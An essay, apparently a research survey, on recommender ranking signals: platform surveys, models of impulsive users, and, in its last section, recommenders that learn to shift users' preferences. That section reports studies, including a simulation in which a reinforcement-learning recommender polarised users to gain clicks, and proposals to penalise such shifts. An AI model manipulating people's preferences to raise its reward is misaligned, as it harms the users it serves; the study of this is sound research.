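YouTube is the best-known early example of a platform using surveys in ranking. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), the company explains that viewing time, like clicks before it, proved a flawed signal, since people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It also asks why they gave a high or low rating, such as whether the video was inspirational. A model trained on these ratings predicts them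 for everyone else, and YouTube holds back some real answers to check the predictions. YouTube's Beaupré, quoted in Search Engine Journal, has since described the aim as learning how viewers "feel about the time they're spending".

TikTok's researchers have published the formula for the last step. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give it as

final score = *w*₁ × *p*(answer 1) + *w*₂ × *p*(answer 2) + … + the other scores,

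where each *p* is the predicted chance of a particular survey answer, each *w* is its weight, and the other scores cover likes, follows and so on.

In the earlier invented example, a comment weight of 10 put a stranger's angry post about parking (0.580) above a friend's holiday photos (0.475). If the model also predicts a 0.6 chance that the user would call the photos worth their time, and a 0.4 chance for the parking post, then giving that prediction a weight of 1 makes the photos rank first, with 1.075 to the parking post's 0.980. With any weight below 0.525, the parking post stays on top. The survey adds information about what the user thinks, but an engineer still has to decide how much it should count.

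TikTok mostly uses its surveys to find bad experiences. It asks users whether they liked a video and whether it was suitable for the platform, and predicts the negative answers. After TikTok launched this system, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

Besides item-level surveys, non-engagement signals include quality scores and user controls such as "see less". Few people use the controls. According to a Meta document cited in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop report, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Rare signals can still be useful. When Facebook trained a model on clicks of the "X" that dismisses a post and used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

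Five of the seven platforms at that workshop were already using item-level surveys in some way. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several participants said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other surveys did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the point. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* calls the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Both descriptions can be true, because many large platforms use surveys somewhere but still rank mostly by engagement.

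### Who answers, and what they are answering

Very few people respond to surveys online. The average response rate is 0.75%, against 4.4% for surveys by post, according to figures in *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019). *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, a question appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of people click on it. Together, these rates come to less than one answer per 10,000 views. The paper's remedy is to give the survey answers a partly separate set of parameters in the ranking model, so that the far more numerous clicks and viewing times don't outweigh them in training.

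The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. The usual correction, which TikTok uses, is to estimate each person's chance of answering and weight each answer by one divided by that chance. In an invented example, TikTok shows a survey 1,000 times to keen users, who answer 10% of the time, and 9,000 times to reluctant users, who answer 1% of the time. Keen users give 100 answers, 80 of them favourable, and reluctant users give 90, 45 of them favourable. Before weighting, 125 of the 190 answers are favourable, or 66%. After weighting, each keen answer counts 10 times and each reluctant one 100 times, so the favourable share is (80 × 10 + 45 × 100) ÷ 10,000, or 53%.

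The correction works only if the company can tell the groups apart. If reluctant users who enjoyed a video are more likely to answer than equally reluctant users who hated it, the logs may not show the difference, and in that case the 53% will still be too high.

Surveys can represent users more evenly than clicks, because a small minority of users produces most engagement, while a company can choose at random whom to survey. But it can lose this advantage by restricting who is asked. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so its survey misses people who swipe away at once.

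Predicting the answers is also hard. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. For a question that half of people answer "yes", well-calibrated predictions of that quality would mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so the two posts in the example above are about as far apart as typical predictions get. The models also rely heavily on behaviour as input, so for the great majority of users, who never answer a survey, "predicted satisfaction" is largely inferred from their own clicks and viewing times. This can still be an improvement, because the models learn from the surveys which clicks tend to go with satisfaction.

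Wording changes the results, too. Workshop participants had often found large differences in the answers when they asked "does this post make you angry?" rather than "would this post make people angry?" On five-point scales, users rarely choose anything other than a four or five. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and then four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

This sensitivity gives companies some room to choose the answer they want. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be fine, but in that case the survey mainly makes a decision the company had already made appear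 to come from users.

An item-level survey measures a user's opinion of one item at one moment. Li and colleagues say that their question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", measures the immediate experience, so it can miss later regret about the whole session. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, which gives people time to reconsider. Satisfaction can also conflict with other aims. YouTube says it won't recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, however satisfied their viewers are.

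### A question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Meta researchers Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proposed asking users about their future behaviour instead. Right after a recommended video on a large social media platform, they asked people how likely they were to return there for more posts of that kind. They tested the wording in interviews with eight people in the United States, then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Separate samples answered whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests. The survey appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped, and the researchers weighted the answers to adjust for non-response.

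To validate the question, Bakhshi and colleagues tried to predict whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal amount of video. A model using people's past activity, that day's activity and some background facts was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to the new question raised this to 83%. For people with little recorded history, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Adding answers to the "worth your time" and interest questions made no significant difference in either group.

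The team then trained a simple model to predict the chance that a given user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. Videos with a predicted chance above 0.76 get a fixed bonus in the ranking. Those below 0.38 lose more points the lower the prediction, and the rest keep their scores. Meta set the lower threshold so that 60% of the predictions behind a demotion would be right, which means users might have answered favourably about up to four in ten demoted videos.

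In a 14-day test on live traffic, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%, other negative feedback by 1.5% and reported content by 1.4%. Likes rose by 0.17%. Sessions per user, the measure of retention, rose by 0.03% (with a margin of error of 0.026), or about three extra sessions in 10,000. The paper labels these changes both as per cent and as percentage points, but only per cent makes sense for a count such as sessions. The fall in complaints is a real and fairly convincing gain for users.

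### Validating against well-being

Evidence that a signal predicts return visits is not evidence that it tracks what is good for users, because a return visit is itself a record of use. This holds even though Cunningham and colleagues distinguish retention from engagement, on the ground that opening an app is an active choice.

The new question makes this worse in one respect, because it asks for a forecast, whereas "Was this video worth your time?" asks for an evaluation. A man who is trying to give up late-night videos, and knows from experience that he will fail, should truthfully answer "very likely". The ranking would then show him more of those videos, and the validation would count his answer as a success because he does come back.

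On this reading, the failure of "worth your time" to predict return doesn't count against the question, and may be evidence that what people find worthwhile differs from what brings them back. The question could also just be a weak one, since most videos are good enough to get a yes. Next-day return can't show which explanation is right. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

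Other companies validate their surveys in much the same way. TikTok points to a strong correlation between favourable survey answers and daily active users. Kuaishou checks that people who say they are satisfied with a video also show more positive behaviour towards it. These checks are awkwardly circular, because surveys are meant to find the cases in which behaviour misleads, and a survey that always agreed with behaviour would pass without finding any.

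To validate a survey question against well-being, a platform would need to measure an outcome outside the app. It could randomly assign users to rankings that give different weights to the predicted survey answer, keep them there for months, and then measure their mood over the past day, their life satisfaction and their relationships. It could test several questions this way and keep the one that improved users' well-being most when used in ranking. Random assignment matters because cheerful people probably rate both videos and their lives more highly, so a correlation between the two ratings would prove little. The platform would also have to contact people who had left. Meta's measure counts every departure as a failure, but some people may have left because they were better off without the app.

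Facebook ran part of such a test in 2018, when it surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group held back from it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, according to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm from the ranking itself is unlikely. But both groups read posts from the same publishers and political parties. If the new ranking had led these sources to post angrier content, both groups would have seen it, and the comparison would have missed any harm it caused.

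In other attempts too, platforms have found it easier to change specific experiences than well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general well-being. One platform at the workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works" after finding that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that making people's lives better overall was much harder. A realistic programme might therefore start with outcomes that are broader than a user's reaction to a single video but narrower than overall well-being, such as sleep, regret about last night's session or contact with friends. The dating app Hinge already does something like this when it asks users how their dates went.

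Time is another obstacle. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms don't withhold changes from a comparison group of users for longer than a business quarter. Academics have so far done little to fill this gap. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender built for research, which surveys its volunteer readers repeatedly. Its developers found almost no published work on how long a change takes to affect people's experience, or how long the effect lasts. They are considering paying readers to answer the surveys.

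## Modelling users who act against their own judgement

Few people answer surveys, so platforms will keep learning most of what they know about users from behaviour. Some economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for better ways to interpret behaviour. They build mathematical models of users who often do things they would rather not do, and work out which records would let a platform estimate what the user gains, which they call "utility". In most of these models, utility means value as the user would judge it on reflection, which is closest to a desire theory of well-being. The papers don't compare utility with people's mood or life satisfaction.

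### The case for trusting choices

There is a good case for the alternative, which is to take behaviour at face value. People know things about their own lives that no platform or regulator knows. A nurse who watches an hour of silly videos after a night shift may have judged correctly that she was too tired for anything else, even if she looks like a victim of the feed. She also gave up an hour she could have spent sleeping or seeing a friend. People give up nothing when they choose one survey answer over another, and they can use their answers to present themselves as the sort of person who prefers documentaries. They may also add up the many sides of their experience only when a choice or a survey question requires it. A survey answer would then be a judgement formed on the spot, as a choice is, but with less at stake, rather than a reading of a level of well-being that already existed.

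*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) contains a recent example of this reasoning. In a month-long field experiment on the platform TipTop, users whose feeds were no longer personalised spent 2.5 hours (35%) less there than the control group, which spent nearly 7 hours. The paper takes this as a sign that users gain value from personalisation. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if personalisation had mainly kept people scrolling after they wanted to stop.

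Defenders of surveys can answer the charge of cheap talk by pointing to cases where choice data fall short. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) note in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* that economists have used survey data on well-being to learn about welfare in such cases. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* takes the middle position that regulators should presume people's choices about their own lives deserve respect, if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. Evidence that a choice makes someone's life worse can overturn the presumption.

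I find it hard to see how choices alone could settle which clicks meet that condition.

A computer program that picks items by a fixed rule also chooses consistently, but nobody would infer that its choices benefit it. Inferring welfare from choices requires a further assumption about how the choices are made, and models of inner conflict make that assumption explicit.

### Two decision-makers in one session

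In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims only to benefit its users but observes only how long they stay, so any harm comes from misreading them.

The user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", whose preferences count as the person's actual ones. A session is a series of items, and four quantities govern it:

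- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could do instead in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, which the paper calls "moreishness".

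If an item appeals to impulse, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the user's reflective side decides whether to continue, and the user leaves once they have had enough. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the user will later act on impulse.

In a simplified case, someone follows a friend's link to a video feed that they would, on reflection, leave at once. After each item, they watch another on impulse with probability *p*, so the expected session is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) items. That is 10 items if *p* is 0.9 and 2 items if *p* is 0.5. If each item is worth 1 to them and the alternative use of the time is worth 3, each item leaves them 2 worse off. They therefore lose 20 on average with the first feed and 4 with the second, yet a platform that compares session lengths will favour the first.

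In the full model a user who expected such a loss would stay away. For someone who does visit,

expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net gain = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the overrun. The table uses the invented values *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Expected items | Net gain to the user |
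|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who keeps raising *p* will see sessions grow longer with each test, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the user's net gain is exactly zero at the setting that maximises engagement. The engineer can't see this coming from session length. In the table, sessions averaging 9 items give the user a gain of 6. A feed with no pull on impulse and a *q* of 8/9 would also average 9 items per session, but the user would gain 18.

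Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user's gain then rises from 10 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, before falling to zero at about *p* = 0.94, where engagement peaks.

Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. For example, two sets of repair videos might both have *p* = 0 and *W* = 1. One set solves the problem quickly (*v* = 4, *q* = 0.5), so people watch 2 videos and gain 6. The other spreads the answer out (*v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8), so they watch 5 and gain 2.5. But how far to trust engagement depends on the platform's content. The paper proves that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users when little of the content is moreish and all of it has about the same value.

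The number of items on a page matters too. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of triggering a user's impulse, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will. A longer page also gives the user's reflective side better options, but the page that maximises engagement is usually longer than the one that is best for the user.

### Finding out which kind of feed it is

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a platform to distinguish these cases. It could survey people after sessions and compare their answers with session length. If *p* is greater than *q*, the user's gain falls with length beyond some point, because the longest sessions are mostly overrun. If *q* is greater, the gain eventually rises with length. The platform could also track how many people use it. Longer sessions among a shrinking group of users suggest that the content is becoming more moreish.

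A third method is to insert reminders to take a break. A reminder gives the user's reflective side a chance to act, so people who still want more will carry on, while those continuing on impulse will tend to leave. If many users leave straight after a reminder, that is evidence of moreishness. This method needs no survey, but the platform has to intervene and observe the response, which is more informative than passive observation.

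Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), however, schedule breaks to increase long-term engagement. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* models interest as a resource that use depletes and rest restores, using ecologists' predator-prey equations. Suppose that, at full interest, recommendations push up a user's visit rate four times as strongly as it decays by itself. Under these equations, replacing half of the recommendations with break prompts raises the long-run visit rate by a third. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on partly simulated data. If the method works as intended, a rise in visits after a platform starts offering breaks is weak evidence about whether its users are better off.

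### Reading utility from return visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of users' returns to try to separate impulsive returns from reflective ones, rather than treating every return as a sign of utility. They assume that people tend to keep returning to a service that is useful to them, whereas the pull of a session that was merely hard to stop soon fades.

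They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are visits:

visit rate now = base rate + the sum, over past visits, of (*A*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *A*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*)).

In this formula, *s* is the time since the past visit. *A*₁ is the expected number of further visits the session triggers through impulse, and *A*₂ is the expected number it triggers through utility. Both depend on how well the session's content matches two lists of numbers describing the user's tastes, one for impulsive tastes and one for reflective ones. The decay rates are *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the crucial assumption is that *b*₁ is larger, so impulse fades faster.

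In the paper's simulations, *b*₁ is 4 and *b*₂ is 1. If time is measured in days and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are both 0.3 for a session, impulse initially adds 1.2 visits a day to the user's rate and utility adds 0.3. A day later, impulse adds 0.02 and utility adds 0.11. Content that brings people back within the hour but not the next day therefore gets a low utility score, and content with a lasting effect gets a high one. The platform can then rank items by the reflective list alone.

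Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, only one set of values fits the pattern of visits. The proof requires that the two decay rates differ, that sessions vary enough to reveal the user's tastes, and that a session's content doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders routinely break the last condition because they choose items based partly on the record of earlier visits.

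The tests used only synthetic data, which the researchers generated from the model itself. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by impulse and utility combined achieved roughly half that, even when the two conflicted only slightly. When the decay rates were equal, the estimates of the user's tastes were very poor.

The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take about 140 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests that a platform could pool the records of similar users, but the platform would have to judge which users are similar before it knows their reflective tastes.

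### Sound choices, poor records

PEAR, a "utility-aware" recommendation policy, addresses a different fault, in a model where users have no inner conflict. At each visit the platform shows users two items, and they take the better one or leave for something else. Most users prefer popular content, but a minority gets much more from niche content. The platform sees whether a user chose an item, but not how much the item was worth to them.

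Suppose a popular item is worth 2 to each of 100 users, and a niche item is worth 10 to ten of them and nothing to the rest. If the platform shows everyone two popular items, all 100 choose one and the total value is 200. If it shows one of each, 90 users choose the popular item and ten choose the niche one, so the total is 90 × 2 + 10 × 10 = 280. Both cases produce 100 choices, so counting choices doesn't reveal the difference in value. With more realistic variation in taste, the count may even be higher with two popular items, since a second one gives most people another chance to find something they like.

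PEAR therefore starts with a mixture of popular and niche content, learns from people's choices who likes the niche content, and adjusts what each of them sees. Trying out niche items reduces engagement only slightly, because users who don't like them can still choose the popular item. The mathematical analysis starts from strong assumptions, such as that the platform knows in advance how the value of niche items varies across users, and that only a small share of users value them highly. It later relaxes some of its assumptions. The evidence for the policy comes from this analysis and numerical experiments, not from a trial on a live service.

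PEAR also depends entirely on people choosing what is better for them. If the niche item were a gambling stream that a tenth of users found hard to resist, the policy would efficiently identify those users and show them more of it.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, has a more optimistic model in which engagement and a good match go together. When the system has little information about someone, it recommends a popular title. With better information, it can recommend the title that suits that person best, and more people watch something. However, part of the increase comes from people whose best title was worth slightly less to them than doing something else. They watch because the recommendation itself adds to the title's appeal. They benefit if this added appeal reflects time saved in searching, but if it is only a nudge, they would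 have been better off doing something else.

### Temptation and the value of doing something else

Unlike *System-2 Recommenders* and PEAR, which ask users nothing, *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) combines users' choices with their ratings. It gives each item an "enrichment" value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a "temptation" value, which is its immediate appeal. The model assumes that people weigh both values when choosing and rating, but give enrichment more weight when rating. If someone gives documentaries five stars but keeps picking celebrity gossip, the gap is evidence of temptation.

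The goal is to maximise the enrichment of what people end up doing, including away from the platform. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 25% in people's choices and temptation 75%.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Celebrity gossip | 1 | 9 | 7.00 |
| Elsewhere: online gambling | 0 | 6 | 4.50 |
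| Elsewhere: revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 3.00 |

The best recommendation for someone who would otherwise gamble is the science show, because they would choose gambling over the more enriching documentary. The best recommendation for a student who would otherwise revise is the documentary, because the student will ignore it and go back to work. In that case a good recommender reduces its own use. This also means that adding an item to a page can do harm, whereas in a standard model people ignore an option they don't want.

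The platform needs to know how valuable people's alternatives are, and Anwar and colleagues propose estimating the average value with short surveys. They tested their method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were choosing between, so the researchers simulated those choices. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, estimated each film's temptation, and then treated the estimates as the truth when they compared ranking methods. Their method beat rankings based on ratings or on clicks. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, so although the ratings came from real people, the tests don't show that temptation affects real people in this way.

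### Habit, social pressure and a lack of alternatives

*System-2 Recommenders* proves that a platform can separate a fast effect from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as utility is an extra assumption, and it fails when something other than benefit keeps bringing people back.

A fixed habit distorts the method's scores very little. If a man opens the app on every train journey, whatever it showed him the day before, his habit raises the base rate but doesn't change the scores of particular content. Content that builds habits is a bigger problem. If short clips get him into the habit, over several months, of reaching for his phone whenever he is bored, their effect fades slowly and the method will count them as useful. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction, but it may be common on the services where such a method would matter most. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video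 Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) analyses large-scale data on short-video users with a model in which past use reinforces later use, and reports severe addiction patterns. An accurate model of compulsion could help a company reduce it, but the paper points out that a company could also use its simulator to promote growth, by keeping adults' use just short of burnout.

Return visits are also correlated with time spent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found in a platform's data that the median wait before a user's next session was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. These data are observational, so keen users may just do more of everything, but impulse could also lengthen a session and hasten the next one. The study also gives some support to the return-visit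 approach, because saving items and exploring them in depth predicted retention better than a lot of shallow browsing did.

Social pressure is harder to detect. A teenager may check a group chat every hour because her friends would notice if she didn't. She may be right to return while everyone else is there, but still wish the whole group used the app less. Her visits can't reveal that wish because she can choose only for herself.

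A user can start watching a feed because his alternatives have got worse, even if the feed has not changed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' formula, let *v* be 2, *q* 0.8 and *p* 0.9. A man whose alternatives are worth 1 would expect a net gain of 5 − 9 = −4, so he stays away. Then his friends move to another city and his alternatives fall to 0.5. His expected gain is now 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, and he starts to watch 14 items a session. The feed is better for him than his remaining alternatives, but his life has got worse. The platform records a very engaged new user and cannot tell from its logs whether he has discovered a feed he loves or his alternatives have got worse.

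Even if a person's impulses could be perfectly separated from their reflective judgements, people could still disagree about which of the two represent what the person wants. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. They question the assumption that each of us contains a rational agent whom psychology merely obstructs. A woman who loves cooking videos but thinks she ought to read more history may be repeating her parents' standards. In that case, her love of the videos could be the better guide to what is good for her.

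Psychologists also question the picture of two rival systems. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which tries to predict which social media sessions people will regret, treats self-control as the result of a single, momentary weighing of reward, effort and what one would miss by not doing something else. Kleinberg and colleagues can reply that their two systems are only a convenient way to describe inconsistent choices. But if the weighing changes with tiredness or boredom, *p* isn't a stable property of the content, and a platform's estimate from the evening may be wrong in the morning. All these models also hold people's tastes fixed, although a recommender may change them.

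### Tests with real users

No published trial appears to have tested *System-2 Recommenders* or PEAR on live users. Experiments with payments and limits have estimated how much of people's use reflects self-control problems, but they don't test whether a platform could recover utility from its logs. The 2026 studies that come closest to such a test mostly let users state or act on their reflective preferences directly.

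*SwitchTube* (2026) gave people a version of YouTube that let them switch between an interface with the usual temptations and one without them. Logs, questions during use and interviews showed that people found switching helpful, for example to begin with a focused search and explore afterwards, despite the worry that making it easy would defeat the purpose. This approach still lets users choose for themselves, as economists favour, but at a moment when their reflective side is more likely to be in control. A platform could also learn which kind of session a user wants from how often they open the plain version.

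*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) used a language model to interview people about the feed they wanted, raising refinements and borderline cases they hadn't considered. Of the participants' judgements, 48% favoured the resulting feed over the baseline, 29% favoured the baseline and 23% were neutral. The gain was largest for people whose first descriptions had left out their more unusual preferences. This suggests that reflective preferences are often incomplete until someone asks the right questions, which fits Infante and colleagues' doubts about a ready-made inner agent. It is also a practical reason not to expect a model to find complete reflective preferences in a log of clicks.

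*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imaginary people with given values. It concludes that ranking by stated preferences could complement ranking by engagement. However, designing a feed for someone else removes the temptation that makes one's own feed hard to manage. *Compass* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it prompts people to reflect while they are looking at their feeds. But its trial lasted ten days and had only 15 participants, recruited through the researchers' personal contacts.

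A large platform could run a more direct test with tools it already has. It could estimate each user's utility from past visits, show break reminders at random, and ask a sample of users the next day whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the estimates were accurate, users with low estimated utility would leave most often when shown a reminder, and would most regret the time they had spent when not shown one.

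## Recommenders that change what their users want

Models that separate a user's impulses from their judgement usually treat both as fixed, but a recommender can change them. Someone who joins a video service for gardening clips may, after a year of its suggestions, mostly want clips about political scandals. A preference shift is a change of this kind caused by the system. Many such shifts are welcome, and people use music services partly to acquire new tastes. The worry is that a system may produce whichever shifts raise its score, and that the company will then judge it by the clicks and survey answers of the people it has changed.

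### Why a long horizon favours changing people

Engineers can train a recommender to pick the item likely to get the most engagement immediately, or to maximise total engagement over weeks or months. Computer scientists call the first kind "myopic". The second kind typically uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of actions and adjusts itself towards those that earned the most reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

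Suppose a man clicks on 40% of the local news items he sees and 20% of the conspiracy videos. Each conspiracy video he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next one by 10 percentage points, up to 70%. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, always shows him local news and gets 12 clicks on average over 30 items. Showing him only conspiracy videos would get an average of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 clicks from the first five and 0.7 from each of the other 25, or 19.5. Both choices average two clicks over the first five items, so a system that looks at least six items ahead can get more clicks by changing his preferences.

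Researchers say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training, whether or not anyone intended it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider users who have two possible sets of preferences and can't go back to the first. They prove that if the second set allows a higher average reward than the system could ever get under the first, changing the user earns the system the most reward once the horizon is long enough. The second set might yield more reward because the platform has more content to match it, because strong tastes produce more clicks than mild ones, or because the user has become easier to predict.

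Myopic systems largely lack this incentive, but they aren't safe either. Clickbait wins the next click but leaves people disillusioned with the feed, and only optimising over a longer horizon would count this against it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, also found that the incentive could reappear when a training procedure regularly replaced the worst-performing systems with copies of the best. Platforms do something similar when they test versions of a feed against each other for weeks and keep the one that retains more users. A company can therefore select for preference shifts even if its ranking formula is myopic.

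In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a standard algorithm on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session it made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own, as some studies of social media have found. With left-wing users, the algorithm spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. It then returned to left-wing articles and got extra clicks. It did something similar with every other user except the centrist.

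The researchers did not program that strategy, but they assumed the polarising effect that made it successful. They also chose an algorithm that provably converges on the best strategy, whereas the neural networks used in industry may not find it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it has too little data or training.

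### Predicting and penalising the shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that a company should predict how a recommender would shift its users' preferences before releasing it, and train it to avoid suspicious shifts.

They start with a model of how preferences change. It represents a user's preferences at a given moment as a list of numbers, and each item as another list. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results gives the item's value to that user. If all items are equally common on a page, the chance that the user picks a particular one is proportional to

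e^(*β* × the item's value),

where *β* measures how consistently the person picks the better item. Suppose a page offers two items worth 1 and 0.5. A user with a *β* of 1 picks the better one 62% of the time, and a user with a *β* of 4 picks it 88% of the time. The average value of a pick is 0.81 for the first user and 0.94 for the second, which is why it can pay to make people predictable.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers train a neural network on the pages a platform showed people and the items they picked. From a user's history, the network estimates how likely various preferences are. The choice formula uses these estimates to predict picks from the next page, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real picks. To test a new recommender, an engineer has it compose the next page for a past user, draws a simulated pick, adds the pick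 to the history and repeats. Many such runs show how the recommender would change people's preferences before any real person has used it.

The forecast alone isn't enough to tell whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" shifts and treat large departures from them as a warning, without defining which shifts are bad. In the first, the user keeps their initial preferences. In the second, the "natural" shift, preferences develop as they would if the user saw random recommendations, which is roughly like having no recommender.

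The penalty works by changing what the recommender maximises:

value by current preferences + *w*₁ × value by initial preferences + *w*₂ × value by natural preferences.

Suppose a scandal clip scores 0.9 on a woman's current preferences, 0.1 on her initial preferences and 0.2 on her natural ones, while a gardening clip scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. A recommender that uses only her current preferences would choose the scandal clip. If it also adds the initial and natural scores, each with a weight of 1, it would choose the gardening clip, which totals 1.8 against 1.2.

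All the evidence for the method comes from simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle. It starts near 130° and drifts towards tastes that are convenient given what the user expects to see. The researchers built in two regions where users choose more consistently, so that a recommender would gain by moving users' tastes there. The table shows the average value of the items users picked over a run when the recommenders could train directly on the simulated users.

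| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system was the most engaging, but its items were worth nothing by the users' initial preferences. The myopic system pushed people in the same direction less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users much closer to both baselines. The penalised system's high total is weak evidence by itself, because the system was trained on that total. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though the paper calls the loss slight. Compared with the ordinary myopic system, the loss is only 8%, which a company might be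 more willing to accept.

A real company would have only the learned model to train on. A penalised system trained that way still reached a total of 15.52 with the "true" simulated users. However, the learned model overestimated the total for the dangerous, unpenalised system, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It did rank the systems in the right order, so a company could use it to compare recommenders but shouldn't rely on it to certify one as safe.

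Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to change users' preferences would be visible, and that real users probably change in more complex ways. "Preferences" in their model are also only what drives a user's next choice, so the model can't represent a long-held wish to watch less.

### Removing the incentive

A penalty subtracts from the reward for changing people but doesn't remove it. Another approach is to make the reward independent of the change.

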